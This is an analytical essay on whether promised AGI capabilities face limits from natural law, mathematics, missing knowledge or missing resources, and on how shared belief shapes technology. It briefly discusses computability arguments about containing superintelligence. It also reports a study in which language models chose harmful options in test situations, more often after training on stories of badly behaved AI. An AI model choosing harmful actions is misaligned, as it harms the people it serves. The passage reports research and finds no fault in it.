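In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) also reject the argument from the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle and claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that people are complex systems, and that nobody can produce a model that captures how such systems behave, with or without a computer. They also argue that people act in non-ergodic environments, which roughly means that the past is not a representative sample of the future.

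But people cope with those same environments without an exact model of them, and it isn't clear why a machine would need one. A system that did week-long office assignments wouldn't have to reproduce the workings of anyone's brain, and it could make mistakes as often as a good employee does. Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger argument when they complain that test questions leak into training data and that developers tune their systems to the tests. These flaws are a reason to think that scores are too high, but they don't show that better systems are impossible.

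### A checker that no budget can buy

Mathematics does rule out some capabilities completely. The standard example is a perfect checker for computer programs. Some programs finish and some run forever, and programmers would love a tool that could always tell which. In 1936 Alan Turing proved a result that rules it out. In modern terms the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that someone has built a perfect checker, *H*. Given any program and any input, *H* correctly reports whether the program will stop.
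2. Write a new program, *C*, that takes the text of a program as its input. *C* uses *H* to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. If the answer is "stops", *C* goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", *C* stops at once.
3. Now run *C* on its own text. If *H* reports that *C* will stop, *C* loops forever. If *H* reports that *C* will run forever, *C* stops.
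4. *H* is wrong either way, so no perfect checker exists.

The argument doesn't depend on the checker's speed, memory or price, so a checker that cost a trillion dollars would still fail. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends the conclusion from whether a program stops to practically every interesting question about what programs compute.

Yet people check programs every day, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge points out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The response addresses an attempt to use computability theory to show that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones, and they have proved that an operating system correctly implements its design. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras'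 theorem still has a proof.

Useful checkers avoid the limit Turing proved by allowing a third answer, "unknown". Spending on better tools, longer runs and programmers who write code that is easy to check can reduce the number of unknowns, but not to zero for all programs. Someone judging a promise should therefore look for words like "any" and "always". Turing's result rules out an AI system that can certify any program it is given, but not one that finds faults in a bank's software that human reviewers had missed.

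Real computers have limited memory, so the stopping problem is solvable for them in principle. A checker could run the program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would mean it would repeat itself forever. But a program with just 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. As far as anyone knows, no method is fast enough to be practical in general. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the work needed to solve it grows explosively with its size, whatever method is used. The best-known mathematical argument against AGI is based on this kind of intractability.

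### The proof that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn

In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists, philosophers and computer scientists published a theorem which, they argued, showed that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training it on data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia. She can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation paired with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program, short enough to fit in her computer's memory, that satisfies

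probability of a human-like behaviour ≥ (human-like behaviours ÷ all possible behaviours) + ε(*n*)

where *n* is the length of the description of a situation, in bits. The fraction in brackets is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in some situation, a guess succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, so long as it shrinks no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. Her learning method may also fail on most attempts, provided that its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

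The other assumptions are just as generous. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, which guarantees that a suitable program exists. They reason that if the task is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data.

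The proof links her task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that either a short and efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published a proof that this problem is intractable.

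Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, run it many times and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If the best program clearly beat chance, she would know a perfect program existed. If none did, she could be nearly certain there was no perfect program. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so she can't have a fast learning method.

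Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind or even one coherent part of it. Building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, they argue, because a quick way to make and join the pieces would also be a quick way to make the whole. If they are right, more money would barely help. If, for example, each extra bit in the description of a situation doubled the work, doubling the budget would let engineers handle descriptions only one bit longer.

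### Replies to the proof

Guerzhoy had already answered this proof in an earlier paper, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), where he points out that the source of the examples changes halfway through the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's task, her examples come from human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some patterns are too hard to learn, and the theorem doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them. Chess players follow the rules, and people mostly write grammatical sentences, so their behaviour has a lot of structure that an arbitrary source lacks. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe Perfect-vs-Chance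 as having no special connection to human cognition.

To show that something is wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels on ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. Every step of the proof still applies, so learning to label those photographs should also be intractable, but researchers trained a neural network to do it well in 2012. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that no computer can feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

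Repairing the proof looks difficult. Its defenders would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would then need to show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The network that learned ImageNet had a design well suited to images, and a design well suited to human behaviour might also exist.

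One possible repair assumes that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results cannot be learned from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do this in their heads. People use pen and paper for long calculations, and learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps. If someone hides the steps, as with a message encrypted with a secret key, the data are unlearnable, but nobody had promised an AI system that could read such messages.

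Van Rooij has also stated the result more cautiously, presenting the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", according to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language research. That wording leaves open the possibility that reasonable assumptions about how human thought works would make human thought learnable.

Another objection starts from evolution. Intractability results of this sort rest on a conjecture, usually written P ≠ NP, that some problems whose answers are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy (2026) argues that if no physical process can feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then their appearance on Earth means either that the conjecture is false or that something astronomically unlikely happened. This is a good reply to the claim that creating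 human-like minds is intractable by any means. It is weaker against the theorem itself, which concerns learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution had no such examples.

Van Rooij and colleagues' explanation for the apparent success of today's chatbots also has a problem. They say that chatbots look human-like only in lenient tests, and that in strict ones they would miss even the low standard set for Dr. Ingenia. But that standard is only slightly better than guessing, and nearly every possible string of characters is gibberish, so a chatbot that replied sensibly to one everyday question in ten would beat guessing by a huge margin. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that the theorem concerns what happens as situations get longer and longer, but then it yields no prediction about any particular length, such as a week of office work.

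The group's warning to their own field is more persuasive. In a news article from Radboud University, where van Rooij and Guest work, the researchers compare AI models to tide tables, which people used long before they knew what caused the tides. Psychologists who want to understand the mind should indeed not mistake such a model for an explanation. But a promise about what an AI system will do usually requires only that the system work, much as a ship's captain needs only an accurate tide table.

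It is still true that no learning method can master everything, so no budget will buy one that does. Nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable either, as Guerzhoy agrees. But the proof gives no reason to think that money spent training AI systems to do human work is wasted.

A claim of mathematical impossibility needs a theorem that covers the promised task under the promised conditions. Few such claims about AI have one. When Guerzhoy translated well-known arguments against language models into the terms of computer science, he found that a surprising number were doubts about whether a model could learn something from a feasible amount of data. Those doubts may well be right, but they concern missing knowledge or resources, and experiments can test them.

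### Does a weak version exist, and does it improve?

It is often hard to tell whether a capability needs a new idea or a bigger budget. A good first test is whether anyone can do a weak version of the task at any price, and whether that version improves steadily with more effort. If both are true, people probably lack resources. If there is no weak version, or if it has stopped improving despite heavy spending, they probably lack an idea.

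Neither natural law nor mathematics rules out programming by AI agents, which could already do short programming tasks in 2024. The length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate has grown for years.

Learning on the job is more doubtful. An employee who is corrected once will usually get the task right for years afterwards, but an AI model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Developers can adjust them after each correction, but this tends to damage the model's existing skills, a problem that researchers described in the 1980s and named catastrophic forgetting. A common workaround is to have the agent keep a file of notes and read it before each task. This weak form of learning helps, but it is far from obvious that a longer file would ever give the agent the skill of an experienced employee.

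The test can mislead in both directions. A weak version of a capability may be improving through a method that will never produce the full capability, which David Bader compares to trying to reach the moon with taller ladders. A capability can also seem to be missing because the scoring is too coarse to detect it. If an answer with one wrong digit gets no credit, a model that is steadily improving at long multiplication will score zero for a long time and then appear to jump. Van Rooij and colleagues cite research suggesting that many abilities of large models seemed to emerge suddenly because of the metric researchers chose. It is therefore worth checking for partial success before concluding that there is none.

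A series of discoveries can produce a smooth upward trend that looks like the result of spending alone. Much of the progress in programming and mathematics since 2024 came from training models on problems whose answers a program can check, which involved a change of method as well as more spending. To separate the effects of spending from those of new methods, researchers hold the method fixed and fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and training compute.

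When a lack of resources is what limits progress, money removes the obstacle about as fast as suppliers can deliver. When knowledge is missing, money pays for people to search for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding the method they need, and that doubling their budget doubles the chance, which is probably optimistic. The chance that they still haven't found it after five years falls from 59% to 33%, which is a large benefit but leaves a substantial risk of failure.

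### LeCun and his opponents

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI lacks an idea it needs to reach human-level intelligence. In 2022 he argued that this requires a world model, which lets a system predict the results of its actions. In his view, training a model to predict text is a poor way to get one. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds systems around world models. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

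Guerzhoy reads LeCun's 2022 argument as one about learning. A large enough neural network can represent almost any mechanism, presumably including a world model, so the question is whether a language model would learn one from text alone. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, while companies have spent years and used vast amounts of data to develop self-driving cars. This suggests that people have some way of learning that the machines lack.

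He has also calculated that if each fragment of text a model produces has a probability *e* of making the answer permanently wrong, an answer of *n* fragments stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 fragments stays correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 fragments almost never does. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on mistakes being permanent. Programming agents now run their code, read the error message and try again. If they couldn't recover from most mistakes, it would be hard to explain how they finish tasks that take people hours.

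LeCun's opponents think that resources are the main thing missing. Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI knows how to build AGI fits this view, as does an older argument from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In a 2019 essay, Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own insights. On this view, a model that predicts text well enough has to learn a lot about the world the text describes, and developers can add images, video and practice in simulated environments.

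The two sides therefore expect different results from the next hundred billion dollars. If the obstacle is a lack of resources, systems of the present kind should keep getting better at acting in unfamiliar surroundings. If LeCun is right, they should improve at text and code but stop improving elsewhere. The ARC-AGI-3 games reward learning by acting, and the best like-for-like score on them rose from almost nothing to above 60% in six months. This counts against a strong version of LeCun's view, in which such systems could hardly learn this way at all. But the games are small and digital, so the progress may not carry over to physical settings such as a kitchen.

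The answer may also differ by capability. Resources seem to be the bigger limit in programming and mathematics, where a program can check millions of attempts. LeCun's diagnosis is more convincing for household robots and for any job that requires learning from a few examples. Investors have funded both his company and his opponents, so their enthusiasm does little to show who is right.

### The 2025 survey, now history

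Most AI researchers once seemed to agree with LeCun, at least that something was missing. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not only language models. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 475 people responded, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. The accompanying report, as summarized in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, found that the systems of the day struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously, had no structured memory of past events, and were poor at reasoning about causes and dealing with the physical world.

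The survey recorded opinions in early 2025, and models have improved since. Of the weaknesses the report lists, they have improved most clearly at long tasks. METR's estimate of the best model's time horizon, at 50% success, rose from about an hour in March 2025 to very roughly 12 hours for a model released eleven months later. Continuous learning has changed less, since models still use a file of notes as a substitute for it.

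These results make some of the respondents' reasons look weaker, but they don't show that the 76% were wrong, because nobody has built a system that is generally accepted as AGI. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" should now include training on problems with checkable answers, which was still fairly new when the survey came out. Someone who had doubted that bigger models would be enough could fairly call this training a missing idea, while an opponent could call it an extension of existing methods.

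### The four obstacles side by side

It makes sense to check for obstacles in the order of the table below. A law of nature or a theorem that applies to the promised capability rules it out, and finding out whether anyone has identified one usually takes little time. Missing knowledge is harder to tell apart from missing resources, and the answer can change within a year. Removing one obstacle may also expose another. For example, a company may buy enough chips and then find that its method has stopped improving.

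| Obstacle | How to recognise it | What money does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural law | Someone can name the law and calculate that the promise would break it | Nothing, unless the promise changes | Erasing 10²⁴ bits a second on one watt at room temperature |
| Mathematics | A theorem covers the promised task under the promised conditions | Nothing for the full task, though it can pay for partial or easier versions | A perfect checker for all programs |
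| Missing knowledge | No weak version exists at any price, or more effort has stopped improving it | Pays for a search that has no delivery date | Lasting skill learned on the job (probably) |
| Missing resources | A weak version exists and gets steadily better with more of the same inputs | Removes the obstacle as fast as suppliers can deliver | Longer programming tasks at 50% success (probably) |

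## Ask whether shared belief can make the promise come true

If a shortage of money, chips or researchers is holding back an AI capability, belief in the promise may help end the shortage, because people who believe it will put up money. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), is the standard account of how a belief can make itself true. It tells the story of a bank that failed because its customers thought it was failing.

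### Banks, painkillers and postal coupons

In Merton's story, the Last National Bank is solvent one Wednesday in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to take their money out, other people see the queue and join it, and within two days the bank is ruined. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the bank's failure as proof that it was true from the start.

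Fear that a bank will fail can make it fail, because a bank lends out most of the money that people deposit. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $20 million in cash and $90 million in sound loans. It is solvent, with $10 million more in assets than it owes. If all the depositors want their money at once, the bank must raise $80 million by selling loans in a hurry. If buyers pay only 80 cents on the dollar, selling every loan raises $72 million, and the bank can't pay everyone. The depositors' fear has made the bank insolvent, even though its borrowers are as able to repay as they were before.

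Merton thought that only human affairs work like this. Astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet, he noted, do not influence its orbit.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes distinguishing such a prophecy from an ordinary accurate belief by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different result. If a teacher gives a pupil harder work because she thinks he is gifted, and he does well because of the harder work, her belief helped to cause his success. If he would have done well anyway, she just judged him accurately. The two cases look alike from outside, so it is easy to claim that a prophecy was self-fulfilling but hard to prove it.

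Even bank runs are weaker evidence for the power of belief than Merton's story suggests. Runs forced some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but Biggs found little evidence that they often caused solvent banks to fail. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed were already weaker than those that survived.

The evidence is better for pain. In experiments where patients thought they were getting an effective painkiller, a dummy treatment reduced their pain by 0.85 of a standard deviation, a large effect. But the patient's own nervous system produces pain, so expectations can affect it directly.

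Investment schemes are closer to the case of AI. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised people in Boston a 50% return in 45 days, supposedly by buying postal reply coupons cheaply in Italy and exchanging them in the United States. By January, 17 people had invested an average of about $100 each. Ponzi paid them with later investors' money, they told their friends, and the sums invested quadrupled every month. About 20,000 people invested in July. For a while, their belief made investments with Ponzi pay 50%. But it didn't help the coupon business, which was so impractical that Ponzi never tried to run it.

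Ponzi's scheme contained two promises, one about what investors would receive and one about a business that would earn it. A company that promises a new AI capability is in a similar position, although it may be entirely honest. Early investors can make money when later ones pay more for the shares, whether or not the system ever works. For belief to produce the system itself, all of the following must happen:

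1. Investors believe that the company will build a system that does a certain task.
2. They therefore give it money.
3. The company turns the money into chips, data, researchers and experiments.
4. Those inputs yield a system that does the task.

A mass withdrawal ruins a bank because the bank has lent out most of its deposits and can't repay everyone at once. Shared belief in AI doesn't guarantee the fourth step in the same way, because that step also requires a method that works.

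### How a promise becomes a requirement

Since the 1990s, sociologists have studied how promises about technology influence the people who develop it. The Dutch researchers Harro van Lente and Arie Rip did much of the early work, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, introduced a journal issue that helped establish the field. The central claim of Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, is that people convert promises into requirements. The process runs roughly as follows:

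1. Researchers or a company promise that a technology will do something valuable, and the promise wins attention.
2. Others repeat it until it becomes a shared expectation. Rivals and governments then feel that they must take part, because they fear being left behind if it comes true.
3. Money and people move into the field.
4. The people in the field divide the promise into targets and dates, which become their research agenda.
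5. Engineers build something and test it.
6. The results raise or lower expectations, or someone rewrites the promise.

The first four steps consist of human decisions, so enough belief can get a technology through them. Success at the fifth step also depends on physics, mathematics and what the engineers know, so a programme can complete the first four perfectly and still fail there.

Van Lente used high-definition television as one of his cases. Japan's public broadcaster had developed an analogue system by the 1980s. European governments and companies launched a competing one in 1986, largely because they didn't want to depend on Japanese technology, and the United States soon joined the race. In 1990 an American company announced that it could fit a fully digital signal into an ordinary television channel, and Europe gave up on its analogue system three years later. The race helped bring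 about high-definition television because it drew funding to several teams looking for a method. But Japan and Europe had spent most of their money on analogue systems, and the method that won was digital.

*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes expectations as crucial for technologies that need continued investment before anyone has demonstrated their usefulness. But the Expectations Network, a group of scholars based at the University of York, observes that early hype often turns out to be vastly out of proportion to what a technology eventually does.

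A vague promise can survive this disappointment better than an exact one. Belsunces Gonçalves cites research that compares technologies with broad, undefined uses to narrowly defined ones such as insulin. When a broad promise fails, its supporters can change direction or rename it and keep their funding. Supporters of a new insulin that doesn't control blood sugar can't do this. AGI is about as broad as a promise can be, so AGI companies can expect several attempts at the fifth step. That raises the chance that one will work, but it also lets an approach that will never work continue for longer.

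Companies can also learn to look successful before anyone tests their technology. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter in a book about the digital economy, describes how firms such as Gartner, which advises companies on what technology to buy, have organised hype since the 1990s. Gartner's analysts rank products and name promising start-ups "Cool Vendors". Start-ups now shape their claims to suit the analysts' categories, and some hire specialist coaches. According to the chapter, analysts can make informed judgements about which promises are more plausible, but they can't verify the promises. A good ranking may therefore bring in customers and funding, but the technology still has to be tested.

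### Moore's law, a prophecy that engineers kept fulfilling

Moore's law is the best example of belief helping to produce a technical capability. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical computer chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten more years, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches a chip uses to compute. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, has 208 billion, spread over two pieces of silicon much larger than Intel's. That is about 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years.

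No law of physics required this pace. Carver Mead, the engineer who popularised the name "Moore's law", said the law was really about human activity and "what you're allowed to believe".

Belief mattered because no company could make a new generation of chips alone. A chip factory needs machines that print patterns with light, chemicals that react to the light, very pure silicon and equipment to test the result, and different companies make each of them. A new version of any one takes years to develop and is useless until the others are ready. A chemical maker that expected the next generation in 2002 would have wasted money if the printing machines didn't arrive until 2006.

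From 1992 the American chip industry dealt with this by publishing a roadmap, and companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. The roadmap set out how small a transistor's parts should be, and what every kind of supplier would have to deliver, in each of the next fifteen years or so. Suppliers could then invest with some confidence that the rest of the industry was working to the same dates. Rivals also kept spending because they had reason to fear that they would lose customers if they fell behind the schedule.

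The roadmap's compilers were also unusually honest about whether resources or knowledge were missing. In the tables, they coloured a target yellow if engineers knew of a manufacturable solution, and red if not. Engineers called the mass of red in the later columns the "red brick wall". The red targets showed researchers where to look, and for decades they found solutions to enough of them in time.

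The chip industry needed a way to print finer patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet light, but the technique arrived about a decade late. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC bought shares in ASML, the Dutch company developing the machines, and promised it €1.38 billion for research. Phones with chips made this way went on sale in 2019. These customers would hardly have financed their supplier for so long without expecting chips to keep shrinking, so their belief probably affected the outcome.

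But belief kept the pace steady only because the industry kept spending more on research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the growth in chip density by the research effort behind it, which they measured as companies' research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. They found that doubling chip density took about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as it had in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher halved about every ten years.

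The smooth curve does not show this cost. The industry could meet it because each generation of chips sold well enough to pay for the next, so its funding rested on a product that already worked. The industry also depended on transistors still working when engineers made them thousands of times smaller, a physical fact that nobody's belief had created.

### The speed that the same industry expected and did not get

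For a long time chips also became faster. A processor works in steps timed by an internal clock. Intel's fastest processor ran at 33 megahertz (33 million steps a second) in 1990 and at 3.8 gigahertz (3.8 billion) in late 2004. Clock speed had doubled about every two years, and the trend looked as dependable as Moore's law.

The industry expected it to continue. In June 2001 Intel's researchers announced an experimental transistor that they said would allow processors to run at close to 20 gigahertz in 2007. The industry roadmap of the same year was more cautious, but still far too high:

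| Year | Clock speed in the 2001 roadmap | Fastest Intel desktop processor by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 gigahertz | 3.8 gigahertz |
| 2010 | 11.5 gigahertz | about 3.9 gigahertz |
| 2016 | 28.8 gigahertz | 4.4 gigahertz |

In October 2004, Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz version of its Pentium 4. Its chief executive, Craig Barrett, knelt in front of a conference audience and jokingly asked for forgiveness. Intel didn't sell a desktop processor that reached 6 gigahertz until 2023, and that one reached that speed only in short bursts.

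Heat was the reason. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

*P* = *α* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *α* is the share of transistors that switch in each step, *C* is the electrical charge they store per volt, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller and reduce the voltage by the same factor. *C* falls by 1.4, *V*² by about 2, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster, so each transistor uses half as much power. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, which means that the chip gets no hotter. Engineers could have more transistors and more speed without paying for either in heat.

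That stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor switches on above a certain threshold voltage. To keep it fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold too. But some current leaks even when the transistor is off, and at room temperature, each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold increases this leakage about tenfold. The figure comes from the energy of random thermal motion, the same *kT* that appears in Landauer's limit, so better manufacturing can't remove this limit from an ordinary transistor. By the early 2000s, leakage was using a large share of some chips' power.

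With the voltage stuck at about one volt, shrinking the transistors and speeding them up again would have doubled the heat from each square millimetre. Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, had warned in February 2001 that on existing trends the company's chips would give off nearly as much heat per unit of area as a rocket nozzle by about 2010. Yet forecasts of higher speeds continued, and so did work on processors designed to reach them.

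Enthusiasts have since run processors at about 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium, so such speeds are physically possible but impractical for desktop computers. Companies instead used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only when a program can divide its work among them.

This is about as close to a controlled comparison as history provides. The same companies forecast gains in both transistor density and clock speed in the same years, with the same customers and similar budgets. They kept increasing density for many years after 2004, while clock speeds nearly stopped rising. Differences in belief don't explain this, because the industry believed both forecasts. If anything, buyers cared more about clock speed, which was printed on the box.

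### Bubbles that leave something useful behind

Some economists and investors defend even excessive belief. Carlota Perez, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), describes five great waves of technology since the eighteenth century. In each, investors funded the new industry in a frenzy, building more infrastructure than it could yet use. After a crash, businesses spent decades putting that cheap infrastructure to work. William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that innovation needs such waste, because careful investors would never fund projects whose value nobody can calculate.

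Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber go further in *Boom* (2024). They see a bubble as a way to coordinate people who would otherwise wait for one another. Few drivers want an electric car before there are chargers, and few companies want to build chargers before there are cars. If everyone becomes overexcited at once, companies build both. Hobart and Huber count Moore's law among their examples, and the roadmap fits their description well.

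The argument is good, but it supports only the claim that a bubble can spread and improve a technology somebody has already shown to be feasible, not that it can create one. Perez dates the start of each wave from an event involving something that already worked: Richard Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771, the trial of the steam locomotive *Rocket* in 1829, Andrew Carnegie's steel plant in 1875, the Ford Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. The investment frenzies came later. In Janeway's account, governments likewise pay for the basic science before speculators arrive.

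Selection bias also makes bubbles look more productive than they are. People remember the ones that left railways and fibre-optic cables behind, but Ponzi's investors left nothing that anyone could use. An AI bubble would leave less durable assets than the railway bubbles did, since chips go out of date much faster than embankments.

### Two kinds of railway in the 1840s

Britain's railway mania allows a more direct test, because investors in the same decade paid for two ways of moving trains. By 1844 steam locomotives had been pulling passengers between Liverpool and Manchester for 14 years. Speculators then bought railway shares so eagerly that by 1847 railway construction took up nearly 7% of national income. Shares lost more than half their value after the peak of 1845, and many investors were ruined. But the open railway network grew from about 2,200 miles at the end of 1844 to about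 6,000 at the end of 1850, and trains still use many of those routes.

The rival was the atmospheric railway, which had no locomotive. Engineers laid an iron pipe between the rails, with a piston inside connected to the front carriage through a slot along the top of the pipe. Pumping stations along the line sucked the air out of the pipe ahead of the train, and the pressure of the air behind pushed the piston forward. A leather flap sealed with grease covered the slot, opening as the train passed and closing behind it.

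People had good reason to take the atmospheric railway seriously. A line of less than two miles opened near Dublin in 1843, and a committee of Parliament reported favourably on the idea in 1845. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, perhaps the most admired engineer in Britain, chose it for the South Devon Railway, where his trains were quiet and clean and reached nearly 70 miles an hour. Robert Stephenson had tested the Dublin line and advised against the system, but he had an obvious interest in the answer because it would have replaced his locomotives.

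The main problem was the leather, which dried out, froze in winter and tore, letting in air and making the pumps work harder. Running an atmospheric train cost a little over three shillings a mile, compared with one shilling and fourpence for a locomotive. Brunel advised the company to give up, and it did in September 1848, after running the service for about a year and spending more than £400,000.

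More money might have helped the atmospheric railway, which received less than steam did. But the South Devon mainly lacked a material that stayed flexible and airtight outdoors for years, and no supplier sold one. The idea was sound. A Brazilian company now runs a short air-driven line at Porto Alegre's airport. The line opened in 2013 with modern materials and a different duct design.

So the mania did what Perez and Janeway would expect for locomotive railways, whose main problems engineers had already solved. It also got the other kind of railway built, but couldn't keep it running. An observer in 1845 could have seen the difference by asking each railway's promoters for a few years of operating costs, which only the locomotive companies could have provided.

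### Fictions that make themselves real

A more radical claim is that a good enough story about the future brings that future about. In the 1990s the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group around the philosophers Sadie Plant and Nick Land at the University of Warwick, called such stories "hyperstitions". Land contrasted them with superstitions, which are merely false, because a hyperstition's existence as an idea helps to make it real. His favourite example was cyberspace. William Gibson made the word famous in his 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, and programmers and investors then tried to build what it described.

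*Sociotechnical Fictions* (Belsunces) makes a related argument that fictions inside science and technology help bring imaginary things into existence by making unbuilt machines easy to picture, creating excitement, and giving people a common goal. One of the paper's smaller examples is Duff, the beer Homer Simpson drinks on television, which people can now buy in supermarkets.

The fictional Duff became a real beer because brewers already knew how to make beer, and the cartoon supplied a name, a label and customers. *Back to the Future Part II* created at least as much desire for a hoverboard in 1989. Inventors have since built a few boards that float over special metal surfaces, but nobody has built one that will carry a child along an ordinary pavement, as the one in the film did.

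Belsunces also discusses Theranos, the blood-testing company. Its story attracted hundreds of millions of dollars and famous board members, but its machines could never reliably run the range of tests it had promised from a drop of blood. The example fits the modest version of the theory, in which fictions mobilise people, but not the claim that fictions make themselves real.

Hyperstition can work through language models in a way the Warwick group could hardly have foreseen, because these models learn from what people write about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) tested the effect of training models on extra invented documents about AI systems. Models trained on more stories of well-behaved AI chose a harmful option in 9% of test situations, compared with 45% for models without the extra documents. Models trained on more stories of badly behaved AI became somewhat worse. In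 this case, a prediction about AI does help make itself true. But the stories changed which of several possible actions a model took. Training a model on a thousand articles announcing that AI can design a working fusion reactor would teach it to repeat the announcement without making it any better at designing reactors.

### Wanting a thing is not a method for making it

Economists had a version of this argument in the 1960s and 1970s, when several studies seemed to show that demand drives innovation. In one of the best known, Sumner Myers and Donald Marquis asked companies about 567 innovations and found that roughly three-quarters began with a need in the market or in production, while about a fifth began with a technical opportunity. If demand alone drove innovation, governments could get the inventions they wanted by creating enough demand for them.

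In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg (1979) criticised these studies mainly for using "demand" to mean almost any recognised need. In economics, demand means what people would buy at a given price. Needs are practically unlimited, so one can be found behind any invention, whether it succeeded or failed. Needs therefore can't explain why a particular invention appeared in one decade and not another.

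The studies also started from innovations that had succeeded, so Myers and Marquis could not have learned from them how often people had wanted something just as much and failed to get it. Tuberculosis, for example, was killing huge numbers of Europeans in 1800, and the rich would have paid almost anything for a cure. They couldn't buy an effective drug until the 1940s, after scientists had identified the bacterium and learned to look for antibiotics in soil microbes. Demand was strong throughout, so it doesn't explain why the drug arrived when it did.

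Mowery and Rosenberg thought that an innovation needs both a market and the knowledge that makes it possible, and that demand often guides inventors' choices among things they already have some idea how to do. The economist Jacob Schmookler had found a similar pattern in railways, where patents rose and fell with purchases of equipment. The inventors behind those patents were mostly improving existing technology.

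Their criticism applies almost unchanged to arguments about AGI. A reliable machine that did any office job would be worth trillions of dollars a year, and promoters often cite such figures as a reason to expect one. That value explains why people are trying to build the machine, but it isn't evidence that they can, since the machine would also have been worth a fortune in 1965, when no one could build it.

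### What studies of AGI hype have measured

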